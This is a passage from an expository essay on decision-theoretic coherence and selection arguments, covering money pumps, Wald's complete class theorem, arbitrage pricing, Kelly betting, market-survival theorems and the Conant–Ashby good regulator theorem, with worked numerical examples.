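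A similar scheme works against people who violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same thing into two lotteries never changes their ranking. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They hold a ticket that leads, with probability 2/3, to an even chance of $3 million, and otherwise to nothing. If the first stage goes well, an exploiter will offer to swap the even chance for a certain million, and they know they will accept. The swap would turn their ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the one-in-three chance of $3 million they have now. They will therefore pay a small sum now to rule out the later offer, although they could refuse it for free.

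Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. For violations of continuity, he finds only what he calls almost a money pump, in which the exploiter receives a fixed payment at an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald developed an argument that does not involve a bookmaker, in work that began in 1939 and led to his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Wald compared decision rules, which assign an action to each possible set of data. A loss function L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is when the true state is θ. The risk of a rule in a state is its average loss over the data that the state could produce. Wald judged dominance by comparing the rules' risks in each state.

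For example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient after a test. The test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The loss is 10 for failing to treat an ill patient, 5 for treating a healthy one, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Risk if ill | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 5 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 2 | 1 |
| Treat if the test is negative | 8 | 4 |

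Following the test dominates both doing the opposite and deciding by a coin toss, which has risks of 5 and 2.5. The first three rules are undominated, and each is a Bayes rule, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss for some prior. If p is the prior probability of illness, following the test has an expected loss of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, compared with 5(1 − p) for always treating and 10p for never treating. Following the test is best when p lies between 1/9 and 2/3. Never treating is best below that range, and always treating is best above it.

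With finitely many states and rules that may randomize, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. Randomizing between two rules gives every point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex region. No point of the region lies below and to the left of an undominated rule, so a straight line (with more than two states, a plane) can pass through that rule with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the prior. If the risks are also bounded below and the region contains its lower boundary, every rule that isn't Bayes is dominated by one that is. Statisticians therefore say that the Bayes rules form a complete class.

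The converse is only partly true. A Bayes rule is undominated if its prior gives every state a positive probability. If the prior gives some state zero probability, the rule may perform needlessly badly there, because losses in that state don't affect the expected loss.

With infinitely many states, Bayes rules still suffice if the set of states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the risks vary continuously with the state, and the available rules meet some technical assumptions. Without compactness, an undominated rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. The standard example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation x, with squared error as the loss. The estimate x is undominated, but no prior produces it. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance v produces x · v/(v + 1), which approaches x as v grows. A limit of Bayes rules can also be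 dominated, as Charles Stein showed in 1956. When there are three or more means to estimate at once, using each observation as the estimate of its mean is dominated.

Wald's theorem takes the loss function as given because dominance compares risks, which are undefined until someone has specified the losses, such as the loss from missing an illness. The theorem also averages losses over the data from the start, so it assumes part of the expected utility formula and adds the prior. Even the prior has no meaning apart from the losses, since doubling every loss in the "ill" state leaves every dominance relation unchanged but changes which prior goes with which rule. Savage's probabilities had the same weakness when utility could depend on the state.

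Being undominated is also a weak condition. A doctor who never treats anyone is undominated, because no other rule does as well with healthy patients. In a hospital where most patients are ill, a process that selected for low average losses would soon replace this doctor. Wald's theorem alone does not justify the replacement, because it does not take into account how often patients are actually ill.

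### Arbitrage

In financial markets, professional traders play the part of the clever bookmaker in sure-loss arguments. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose and has some chance of a gain, or that pays a sum at once with no later obligation. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which Stephen Ross, Michael Harrison and David Kreps developed in the 1970s, applies this idea to the prices of a whole market. Its simplest version assumes one trading period, finitely many possible states, and no cost or limit on buying, selling and borrowing. Under these assumptions, there is no arbitrage if and only if there is a set of positive weights on the states, summing to one, for which every asset's price equals the discounted weighted average of its payoffs.

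If a share costs $100 today and will be worth $120 or $90 tomorrow, and the interest rate is zero, the weights must be 1/3 and 2/3, because 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 90 = 100. An option to buy the share tomorrow for $105 will be worth $15 or nothing, so its price must be 1/3 × 15 = $5. If someone offers it for $4, a trader can borrow half a share, sell it for $50, buy the option, and set aside $45, which leaves $1. If the share rises, the $45 and the option's $15 exactly cover the $60 needed to buy back half a share. If it falls, half a share costs exactly the $45 set aside, so the trader keeps the $1 in both cases.

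The weights behave like probabilities, but they need not match anyone's beliefs. Every trader might think the share is as likely to rise as to fall and still refuse to pay more than $100 for it because they dislike risk. Each weight reflects both the probability of a state and how much an extra dollar is worth in that state.

The weights may not be unique either. If the share could also end the day at $100, many sets of weights would fit its price, and any option price strictly between $0 and $5 would be free of arbitrage.

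This argument comes closest to describing a selection process, because people search for the errors and profit from them. But they remove only the mispriced option. The person who sold it for $4 has lost a dollar and may make the same mistake again.

### Several utilities instead of one

These arguments don't show that a person must be able to rank every pair of options, a requirement called completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had left it to others to develop a utility theory without it, and Aumann did so in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it is false of real people and hard to accept even as an ideal.

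If the person prefers L to M, a single utility function still gives L the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. In a correction two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as first stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered both directions by using a set of utility functions. If the prizes form a compact metric space and preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set 𝒰 such that

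L is at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in 𝒰.

Suppose a patient judges treatments by two utilities, one for length of life and one for comfort, and prefers one option to another only when it scores higher on both. Treatment A scores 10 and 4, and treatment B scores 4 and 10, so the patient prefers neither. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent patient would prefer any improved version of A to B, and this patient doesn't prefer even a version that scores 11 and 5. Treatment C scores 6 on both. The patient prefers neither A nor B to C, but does prefer a coin toss between A and B, which has an expected score of 7 on both.

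A single function, such as the sum of the two utilities, would misrepresent the patient's preferences. The sum is 16 for the improved A and 14 for B, but the patient does not rank these treatments. The set of functions is unique only in a limited sense, because adding a weighted average of the two functions to it would not change the preferences it represents. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the approach to preferences that may also violate transitivity and continuity, provided they satisfy independence.

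These are representation theorems and don't involve an exploiter. Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete preferences needs additional premises, which later became central to the dispute over AI.

### Whether avoiding a pump requires the axioms

Economists also doubted that money pumps support the axioms. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, thought the question remained unresolved partly because nobody had a suitable framework. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism". Some such requirement is needed because anyone can avoid a money pump by never trading. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a consistent ordering of options and the sure-thing principle, they had to add two further conditions.

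The academic with three contracts could avoid being money-pumped by remembering past contracts and never accepting a worse version of one they hold or have held. In the Upfront Money Pump, they would then refuse to pay the first dollar, take B at the second offer, and leave with their money.

Gustafsson discusses such escapes as resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan that one would otherwise abandon, and rejects every version of it. If the academic still prefers A with $1 less to what will follow a refusal, they follow the rule against their own preference. If adopting the rule changes their preferences, they escape by giving up their cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. They might instead care for its own sake about not having been pumped. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because once a contract is out of reach, the fact that it was once available is a sunk cost.

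The argument depends on decision-tree separability, his name for the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. People who think that plans and promises to oneself should count in a choice will not accept it. But the dispute hardly matters for a selection argument, because a process that selects for wealth favours the academic who keeps the dollar, even if the habit that saved it is irrational.

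Gustafsson answers the objection that money pumps are rare by saying that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to meet. He is therefore not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. That is a reasonable position for a theory of rationality, but a selection theorem has to establish usefulness.

### Whether markets exploit inconsistent people

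In the lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) distinguishes two conclusions that economists draw from exploitation arguments. One is that exploitable consumers will go bankrupt and so matter little to the economy. The other is that such ruinous trades are rare in practice, so the preferences behind them must be rare too. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a market would exploit people with such preferences if they existed.

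Someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life might value it at $10 million, but in a competitive market they pay the same price as everyone else. A farmer could charge them more only if they believed that only that farm's apples would save them, and the farmer knew it.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) formalised this idea in *Safety in Markets*, proving that in competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, as long as their preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that the utilities of different periods add up.

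In an example from the lecture notes, a consumer owns 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day they give that day full weight and every later day half weight, but they wrongly expect that tomorrow they will weigh the remaining two days equally. Utility on each day is the logarithm of that day's consumption.

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
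| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A monopolist first sells the consumer an even split of consumption over the last two days. The next day, the consumer wants more immediately, and the monopolist sells them that too. The consumer ends up with less on every day than they started with, and the monopolist gains about a third of a unit. Competitors would undercut the monopolist's margin on each trade, so the consumer would still change their mind but end up where they began.

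Competition doesn't guarantee a good result. If the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, competitive trading leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so there is no Dutch book, but each day's self prefers the original allocation. Laibson shows that this happens even to someone who predicts their own behaviour correctly, because today's self can't stop tomorrow's self from trading.

The theorem implies that competitive markets would contain no Dutch books even if unusual preferences were common, so one can't infer from the rarity of Dutch books that such preferences are rare. Laibson and Yariv add that usual and unusual preferences still lead to different market outcomes, so an economist can test for them by other means. But the theorem doesn't cover the academic with three contracts, because each day's preferences in the model come from a utility function and so contain no cycle.

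Its other assumptions also matter. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) allowed for transaction costs and found that Dutch books then become plausible, but only for people with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces time-separability with a different condition on how tastes change, and notes that a consumer with changing tastes is in general vulnerable.

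Naive people can also keep losing money in a competitive market without a Dutch book. In a model by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson, banks charge fees that some customers fail to foresee. Suppose an account costs $100 a year to run and half the customers incur $60 in avoidable fees. Competition pushes the basic price down to $70, so the naive customers pay $130 and the careful ones pay $70, plus the small effort of avoiding the fees. An honest rival that charged everyone $100 would attract none of the careful customers. It would also gain nothing by educating the naive ones, because once they understood the fees they would stay with their bank and pay $70. The naive customers lose money every year, but whether they disappear from the market also depends on what they earn and save.

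## Economic theorems about which traders survive, 1950–2019

Economists have studied how markets remove people and firms since 1950, when Armen Alchian proposed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* to do without the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a firm with an uncertain future cannot maximize profit even if it wants to, because each action could lead to a range of profits and the ranges overlap. But only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended.

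### Firms that survive without foresight

In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of the travellers knew. Similarly, suppose wages rise and no manager adjusts their workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so average labour use falls among the surviving firms.

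In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian had. He argued that firms whose habits happen to match profit maximization will prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit. Alchian had argued only that a survivor has to do better than its actual competitors, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". He also thought long survival may be luck, and illustrated this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article as a revival of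 their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the maximization he set out to replace.

Later theorems mostly supported Alchian's caution. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose owners choose how much of the earnings to withdraw. Owners who maximize the expected value of their dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The rules that give the best chance of survival therefore differ from those that maximize expected profit. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. A method's profitability depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have the capital, so capital may keep moving between firms without settling.

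### The Kelly criterion

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a gambler has a private wire that brings the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The wire is noisy. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, the teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can bet at even money. A gambler who always stakes the fraction f of their wealth will multiply it by 1 + f with each win and by 1 − f with each loss. Over many bets the proportions of wins and losses approach 0.6 and 0.4, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

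g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2. The gambler whose wealth grows fastest therefore stakes 20% of it each time, and g(0.2) is about 0.020.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Growth of log wealth per bet | $1 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | $4.50 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | $7.49 |
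| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | $0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | $0 |

Staking everything on each bet maximizes expected wealth. After 100 bets the expected value of a starting dollar is about $83 million, but all of it comes from the case in which the gambler wins every bet, which has probability of about 1 in 10²². In every other case the gambler is broke, and if the betting never stops, ruin has probability one.

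With logarithms to base 2, the best growth rate is 0.029 bits per bet, which is exactly the mutual information between the wire's message and the result of the game. This equality was Kelly's main interest, as an engineer looking for a meaning for information rates that did not depend on codes. He added that the logarithm had "nothing to do with" the value the gambler placed on money. It appears because each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add, and the law of large numbers applies to sums.

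Kelly's criterion depends on reinvestment. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings then add up instead of compounding, and he will almost surely get ahead of other gamblers by putting the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Kelly proved his result only against gamblers who always divide their money in the same way, and Leo Breiman later extended it to strategies that change over time.

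### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades opposing the use of Kelly's rule as advice. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he attacked the belief that maximizing growth approximately maximizes everyone's expected utility if the sequence is long enough. An investor whose utility from final wealth w is −1/w weighs losses more heavily than a logarithmic investor does. In the baseball example, this investor's best stake is about 10%, however many bets remain.

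Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports that he and a colleague simulated a series of 700 bets a thousand times, with an expected profit of 14% of the stake on each bet. Betting the Kelly stake turned the initial $1,000 into more than $100,000 in 166 of the runs, but left only $18 in the worst run. Betting half the Kelly stake passed $100,000 in only one run, and left $145 in the worst.

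Samuelson accepted that the growth maximizer would probably end up richer, but he did not want to take the risks involved. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper written in words of one syllable, he granted that such a person would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays.

This concession is enough for a selection argument, because a process that rewards wealth favours the 20% gambler whether or not anyone prefers that stake. The advantage may take a long time to appear, though. The 20% gambler has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of the 10% gambler after 100 bets, and about a 94% chance after 1,000. If the process stops early, or removes anyone who has a bad year, it may favour the smaller stake.

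### The evolution of attitudes to risk

Biological populations also grow by multiplication, and in the 1990s the economist Arthur Robson began to work out which preferences natural selection would produce as a result. Suppose an animal can feed in a safe place and have three offspring, or in a risky place and have one or six with equal probability, an average of 3.5.

If each animal's luck is independent, a large population that takes the risk multiplies by about 3.5 in every generation and soon outnumbers a cautious one. If the risk is a drought that affects every animal at once, the population either stays the same size or grows sixfold in each generation. Over one good and one bad generation it grows sixfold, while the cautious population grows ninefold. Selection therefore favours risk-taking in the first environment and caution in the second, although an individual animal has the same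 chances in both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory ignores this difference because it treats two lotteries with the same outcomes and probabilities as the same lottery. An animal that distinguishes between them violates the theory, but its descendants benefit. *Alignment by Socialization* applied a model by Brennan and Lo, which depends on the same arithmetic, to copies of an AI agent.

### Traders who set each other's odds

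Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on what the traders buy. Suppose each day has a 60% chance of rain, independent of other days, and traders can buy two Arrow securities, one that pays $1 if it rains that day and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Ada and Ben reinvest all their wealth each day. Ada knows the true chance and puts 60% of her wealth into the rain security and 40% into the other. Ben believes the chance is 50% and splits his wealth equally.

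Ada and Ben pay the same prices, so prices cancel when we compare their wealth. A rainy day multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the multipliers of the gambler who stakes 20%, so the logarithm of the ratio again grows by 0.020 a day on average, and in the long run Ada owns almost all the wealth.

The general measure of accuracy here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a trader's belief b from the true distribution π:

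D(π, b) = Σ π(s) · ln(π(s)/b(s)).

The divergence is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. For Ben it is 0.020. A trader who believes the chance of rain is 70% is also wrong by ten percentage points but has a divergence of 0.023, so Ben would drive that trader out if Ada were absent. If two traders have different beliefs with equal divergences, neither drives the other out. According to QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a set of lectures on computational economics, their shares never stop swinging between values near zero and values near one.

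In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley studied markets in which traders follow any fixed rules for saving and investing. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader with Ada's rule has the highest growth if nobody saves a larger fraction of their wealth. But a trader with correct beliefs can still follow a bad rule. Suppose a newcomer knows the true chance of rain, doesn't mind risk, and is too small to affect a rain price of $0.50. The newcomer will put everything into the rain security and most likely go broke within days, while Ben survives with his mistaken belief.

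Mistaken beliefs can even help. In 1991 Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market if their trades did not affect prices. In the baseball bets, the investor with utility −1/w stakes 10% when they correctly believe that the wire is right 60% of the time. If they wrongly believe that it is right 70% of the time, their overconfidence offsets their caution and they stake about 21%, which is almost exactly the growth-maximizing stake.

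### When accurate beliefs decide survival

In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), traders choose how much to save. Sandroni found that among traders with the same discount factor, the weight they give to utility one period later, those who make accurate predictions drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This covers complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event.

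The reason that attitudes to risk drop out is visible in the condition for an optimal allocation. After any history h of t days, Ada's and Ben's marginal utilities, u′, must satisfy

β_A^t · P_A(h) · u′_A = k · β_B^t · P_B(h) · u′_B,

where P_A(h) and P_B(h) are the probabilities they gave to that history at the start, and k is a constant. Otherwise both could gain by trading consumption after h for consumption after some other history. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that ln(u′_A/u′_B) grows on average at the rate S_B − S_A, where each trader's survival index is

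S = ln β − D(π, b).

If Ben's index is lower, his marginal utility grows without limit relative to Ada's. The model assumes that total consumption is bounded, so Ada's marginal utility cannot shrink to zero. Ben's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as his consumption approaches zero. With a more cautious utility function, his consumption may fall at a different speed, but it still approaches zero. The model also assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite at zero consumption, which excludes the newcomer who was willing to go broke.

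Blume and Easley give a more intuitive explanation. Ben is certain that half of all days will be rainy in the long run, so he thinks futures where 60% are rainy have no chance of happening. He will sell everything he would own in those futures in exchange for more consumption in the futures he expects. Ada makes the opposite trade, and the futures where 60% of days are rainy are the ones that occur.

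Under this index, patience can also compensate for error. If Ada's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is ln 0.95 = −0.051 and his is ln 0.98 − 0.020 = −0.040. Ada then vanishes despite her correct beliefs, because she consumes her wealth too early.

The same framework covers traders who learn. All else being equal, the market favours Bayesians whose priors include the truth, and among these, those with fewer parameters to estimate. A trader who already knows that the weather on different days is independent, and has to learn only the chance of rain, will outlast one who also has to learn how each day's weather depends on the day before. Both eventually learn the truth, but the second loses too much while learning. Blume and Easley later showed that the earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

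### Where the result fails

The argument from optimal allocations does not apply when markets are incomplete. Suppose the only asset is a share, and optimists have bid up its price. In a complete market, a trader with correct beliefs could sell the optimists claims on the outcomes whose probability they overestimate. Here she can only choose how much of the overpriced share to hold, and she may sensibly prefer to spend more now and save less. Blume and Easley constructed examples in which rational traders vanish for this reason, while the optimists keep saving and survive. Survival in incomplete markets can therefore depend on traders' utility functions as well as on their beliefs and patience. Sandroni pointed out, however, that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs still have an advantage in these markets.

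The theorems also assume that a trader adds up discounted utilities from different dates. Many financial economists instead use recursive preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. Borovička found that under these preferences, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive or even dominate for a wide range of empirically plausible parameter values. Even traders with arbitrarily large errors can coexist with rational ones under assumptions common in the asset-pricing literature. This seriously limits what one can infer from a market's age about the accuracy of its participants' beliefs.

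Selection can also discard useful information. If one trader overestimates the chance of rain and another underestimates it, the average of their estimates may be more accurate than either, but that advantage is lost if only the more accurate trader survives. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends Sandroni's and Blume and Easley's model to traders who adjust their beliefs towards a market consensus without being fully rational. Under some conditions, traders with opposite biases then both survive, and the market's predictions are more accurate than those of its best trader.

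### When a group has no single utility function

Even if every surviving trader maximizes expected utility, the group may not behave like one such trader. Economists often assume it does when they model a whole population as a "representative agent". In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018, revised 2019), Jackson and Yariv determined when a group's average utility has the same form as its members' utilities.

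Their answer depends on whether the members share an outcome. Suppose two people share a reward x, and each has constant relative risk aversion, which means that their caution about gambles on a given percentage of the reward doesn't depend on its size. One has a coefficient of 0.2 and the other, who is more cautious, has 0.8. If their utilities are weighted equally, the pair's coefficient is 0.5 at x = 1 but only 0.24 at x = 100, because the more cautious person's utility matters less as the reward grows. The pair still maximizes an expected utility, but not one with constant relative risk aversion.

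When people receive separate allocations, the problem is worse, even if their tastes are identical. If two people each have utility √x, splitting $100 equally gives a total utility of 14.1, while giving it all to one of them gives 10. No function of the total amount alone can produce both numbers. Jackson and Yariv proved that a representative agent exists in this case only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, apart from a personal constant, so everyone is indifferent to risk.

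The economist William Gorman had found a similarly narrow condition for demand in 1953, showing that total demand depends only on total income if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, and not otherwise. When people would spend it differently, demand can change as money moves between them, as in Wentworth's example of the Apple and Google shares. In a complete market one can still describe an equilibrium as maximizing a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, but the weights depend on how much each trader owned at the start.

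Traders who all follow Ada's kind of rule are an exception. If each divides their wealth according to their own beliefs, the price of a security is the average of those beliefs weighted by wealth, and trader i's share of the wealth after state s is

w_i · b_i(s) / Σ w_j · b_j(s).

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of prior probabilities. If Ada and Ben start with equal wealth, the rain security costs $0.55. After a rainy day, Ada owns 54.5% of the wealth and the price rises to about $0.555. A Bayesian who initially gave equal probability to Ada's and Ben's views would have made forecasts that matched the price on both days. Neither Ada nor Ben has changed their mind, and the "posterior" is just the distribution of wealth between them.

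### Behaviour and internal structure

The same gap between behaviour and mechanism exists within each trader. Ada's wealth grows because she puts 60% of it into the rain security, and it would grow just as fast if she had chosen 60 because it was her lucky number. It would be hard to tell the overconfident investor with the 21% stake from a well-informed investor with logarithmic utility if we saw only their bets on baseball. Blume and Easley assign each trader a belief and a utility function, then derive who survives. Their theorems don't show that a trader who survives must have either one.

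We could infer more about the surviving traders if the environment changed. If the chance of rain fell to 40%, a trader who had estimated it from weather records could adjust, while one who relied on a lucky number would keep buying too much of the rain security and lose money to anyone who had noticed the change. Selection would then favour traders whose portfolios respond to evidence roughly as a Bayesian's would, so something in those traders must carry information about past weather. The market theorems do not determine what form that information takes, or whether the trader stores anything that resembles a probability.

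## The good regulator theorem of 1970 and what it proves

The market theorems don't establish what a successful trader has to contain. Researchers in cybernetics gave a famous answer to the same question for anything that controls something else, such as a brain or an airport control tower. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with coining the field's name in 1948. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's leading figures, set out the subject for biologists in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His ultimate aim was to find principles for restoring a sick patient to normal function.

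### Requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, limits what a regulator can achieve with few actions. A regulator is a system that acts to keep an outcome steady or within bounds. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather and the gardener can only open or close a vent. If the same vent setting always leads to different temperatures in different weather, one of the settings has to serve for at least four kinds of weather, so the greenhouse will have at least four different temperatures. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

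V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, measured here as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. E is the outcome, D the disturbance and R the regulator's action. K is the variety that buffering, such as thick walls, removes without any action. For the greenhouse, K is zero, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four temperatures.

People often cite a stronger version, in which a regulator needs at least as many actions as there are disturbances. This is false in general because of buffering. A bacterium looking for food can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with an environment full of different foods and poisons.

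The law concerns how many actions a regulator has but does not specify how the regulator should choose among them. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant addressed that question in 1970.

### Success as low entropy

Engineers at the time built models of air traffic or the flow of money between banks because they expected the models to help, but some other method might have worked as well. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that modelling was necessary. If they were right, designers would know to start with a model, and neurophysiologists would know that the brain must make models.

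Conant and Ashby illustrate their variables with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbance D includes the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The system S covers the dynamics of the bird and the gun, and the regulator R covers what happens in the hunter's brain. D affects both S and R, which together determine the outcome Z through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S).

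Conant and Ashby prove their theorem for a definition in which regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible. They also discuss the more obvious definition, in which a good regulator always brings about a good outcome, such as hitting the bird. One advantage of entropy is that it applies even when observers can only classify the outcomes, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

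Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, not how desirable it is. By this measure, a hunter who misses every bird regulates as successfully as one who hits every bird, because both have an outcome entropy of zero. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have considered confining the outcome the hard part, and where to confine it more a matter of choice. This is reasonable for a thermostat, whose target temperature can be set with a dial, but less so for the hunter.

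Conant and Ashby mainly have in mind regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before the disturbance does any harm. When ice-cold air blows over a cow, nerves in its skin trigger a response before its blood has cooled, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. A centre in the cow's brain also reacts to drops in blood temperature, but it can never hold the temperature perfectly steady because it acts only after a drop.

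### The proof

In their proof, Conant and Ashby represent a regulator as a set of probabilities P(r given s), one for each action r in each state s of the system. The probabilities of the states are fixed. They first show that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

Suppose S is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the regulator also chooses 0 or 1. Z is the exclusive-or of the two, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the regulator always matches a 0 but matches a 1 only three-quarters of the time, Z is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and its entropy is 0.54 bits. The regulator can lower the entropy by choosing 1 more often when S is 1, which moves probability from the rarer outcome, Z = 1, to the more common one, Z = 0. If it always chooses 1 when S is 1, Z is always 0 and the entropy is zero.

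The same move works in general. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Let z₁ be at least as probable overall as z₂, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the regulator shifts a small probability δ from the second action to the first, the entropy changes at the rate

log((p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)),

which is negative. The shift lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. It follows that in any given state, every action an optimal regulator ever takes leads to the same outcome.

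The regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. But it can always take the same one of those actions in a given state without changing any outcome, and a function h then assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator the simplest, and their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states.

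To shorten the proof, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails in the coin example, because a regulator that always does the opposite of S makes Z always 1, which also has zero entropy. The proof still holds, since its argument applies to each optimal regulator separately.

### A constant action as a model

In the exclusive-or case, calling the optimal regulator a "model" is somewhat justified, because anyone who sees its action and knows whether it copies or reverses the coin can tell how the coin landed. If Z instead equals R whatever the coin shows, the same four regulators produce very different entropies of Z than in the exclusive-or case.

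| Regulator | Z is the exclusive-or of R and S | Z equals R |
|---|---|---|
| Copies S | 0 | 1 |
| Does the opposite of S | 0 | 1 |
| Always chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses its own coin | 1 | 1 |

In the second case the regulator should always choose the same action. Under Conant and Ashby's definition this regulator is still a model of the coin, because a rule that assigns the same action to both states is a function. Yet its action carries no information about the coin. The regulator that tracks the coin is one of the worst available, and a process that selected for steady outcomes would eliminate it.

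Thobani gives a similar example about golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter, and the simplest regulator is a putter fixed at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Its angle is a function of the hole's location only because it never changes. A golfer who aims at the hole with a slight random wobble is just as successful, and an observer could infer a good deal about where the hole is from the angle of the putter. But because of the wobble, the angle is not a function of the hole's location, so this golfer does not meet the definition, even though the fixed putter does.

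"Simplest" also has a narrow meaning here. Thobani points out that the measure of complexity is H(R given S), the randomness left in the action once the state is known, and that a regulator without noise could take more work to build than one with some. A lookup table with a billion rows and a putter fixed at 63 degrees are equally simple in this sense, since neither has any randomness. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a lookup table from a compact program, which a result about internal structure would have to do.

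### The title and the authors' own comment

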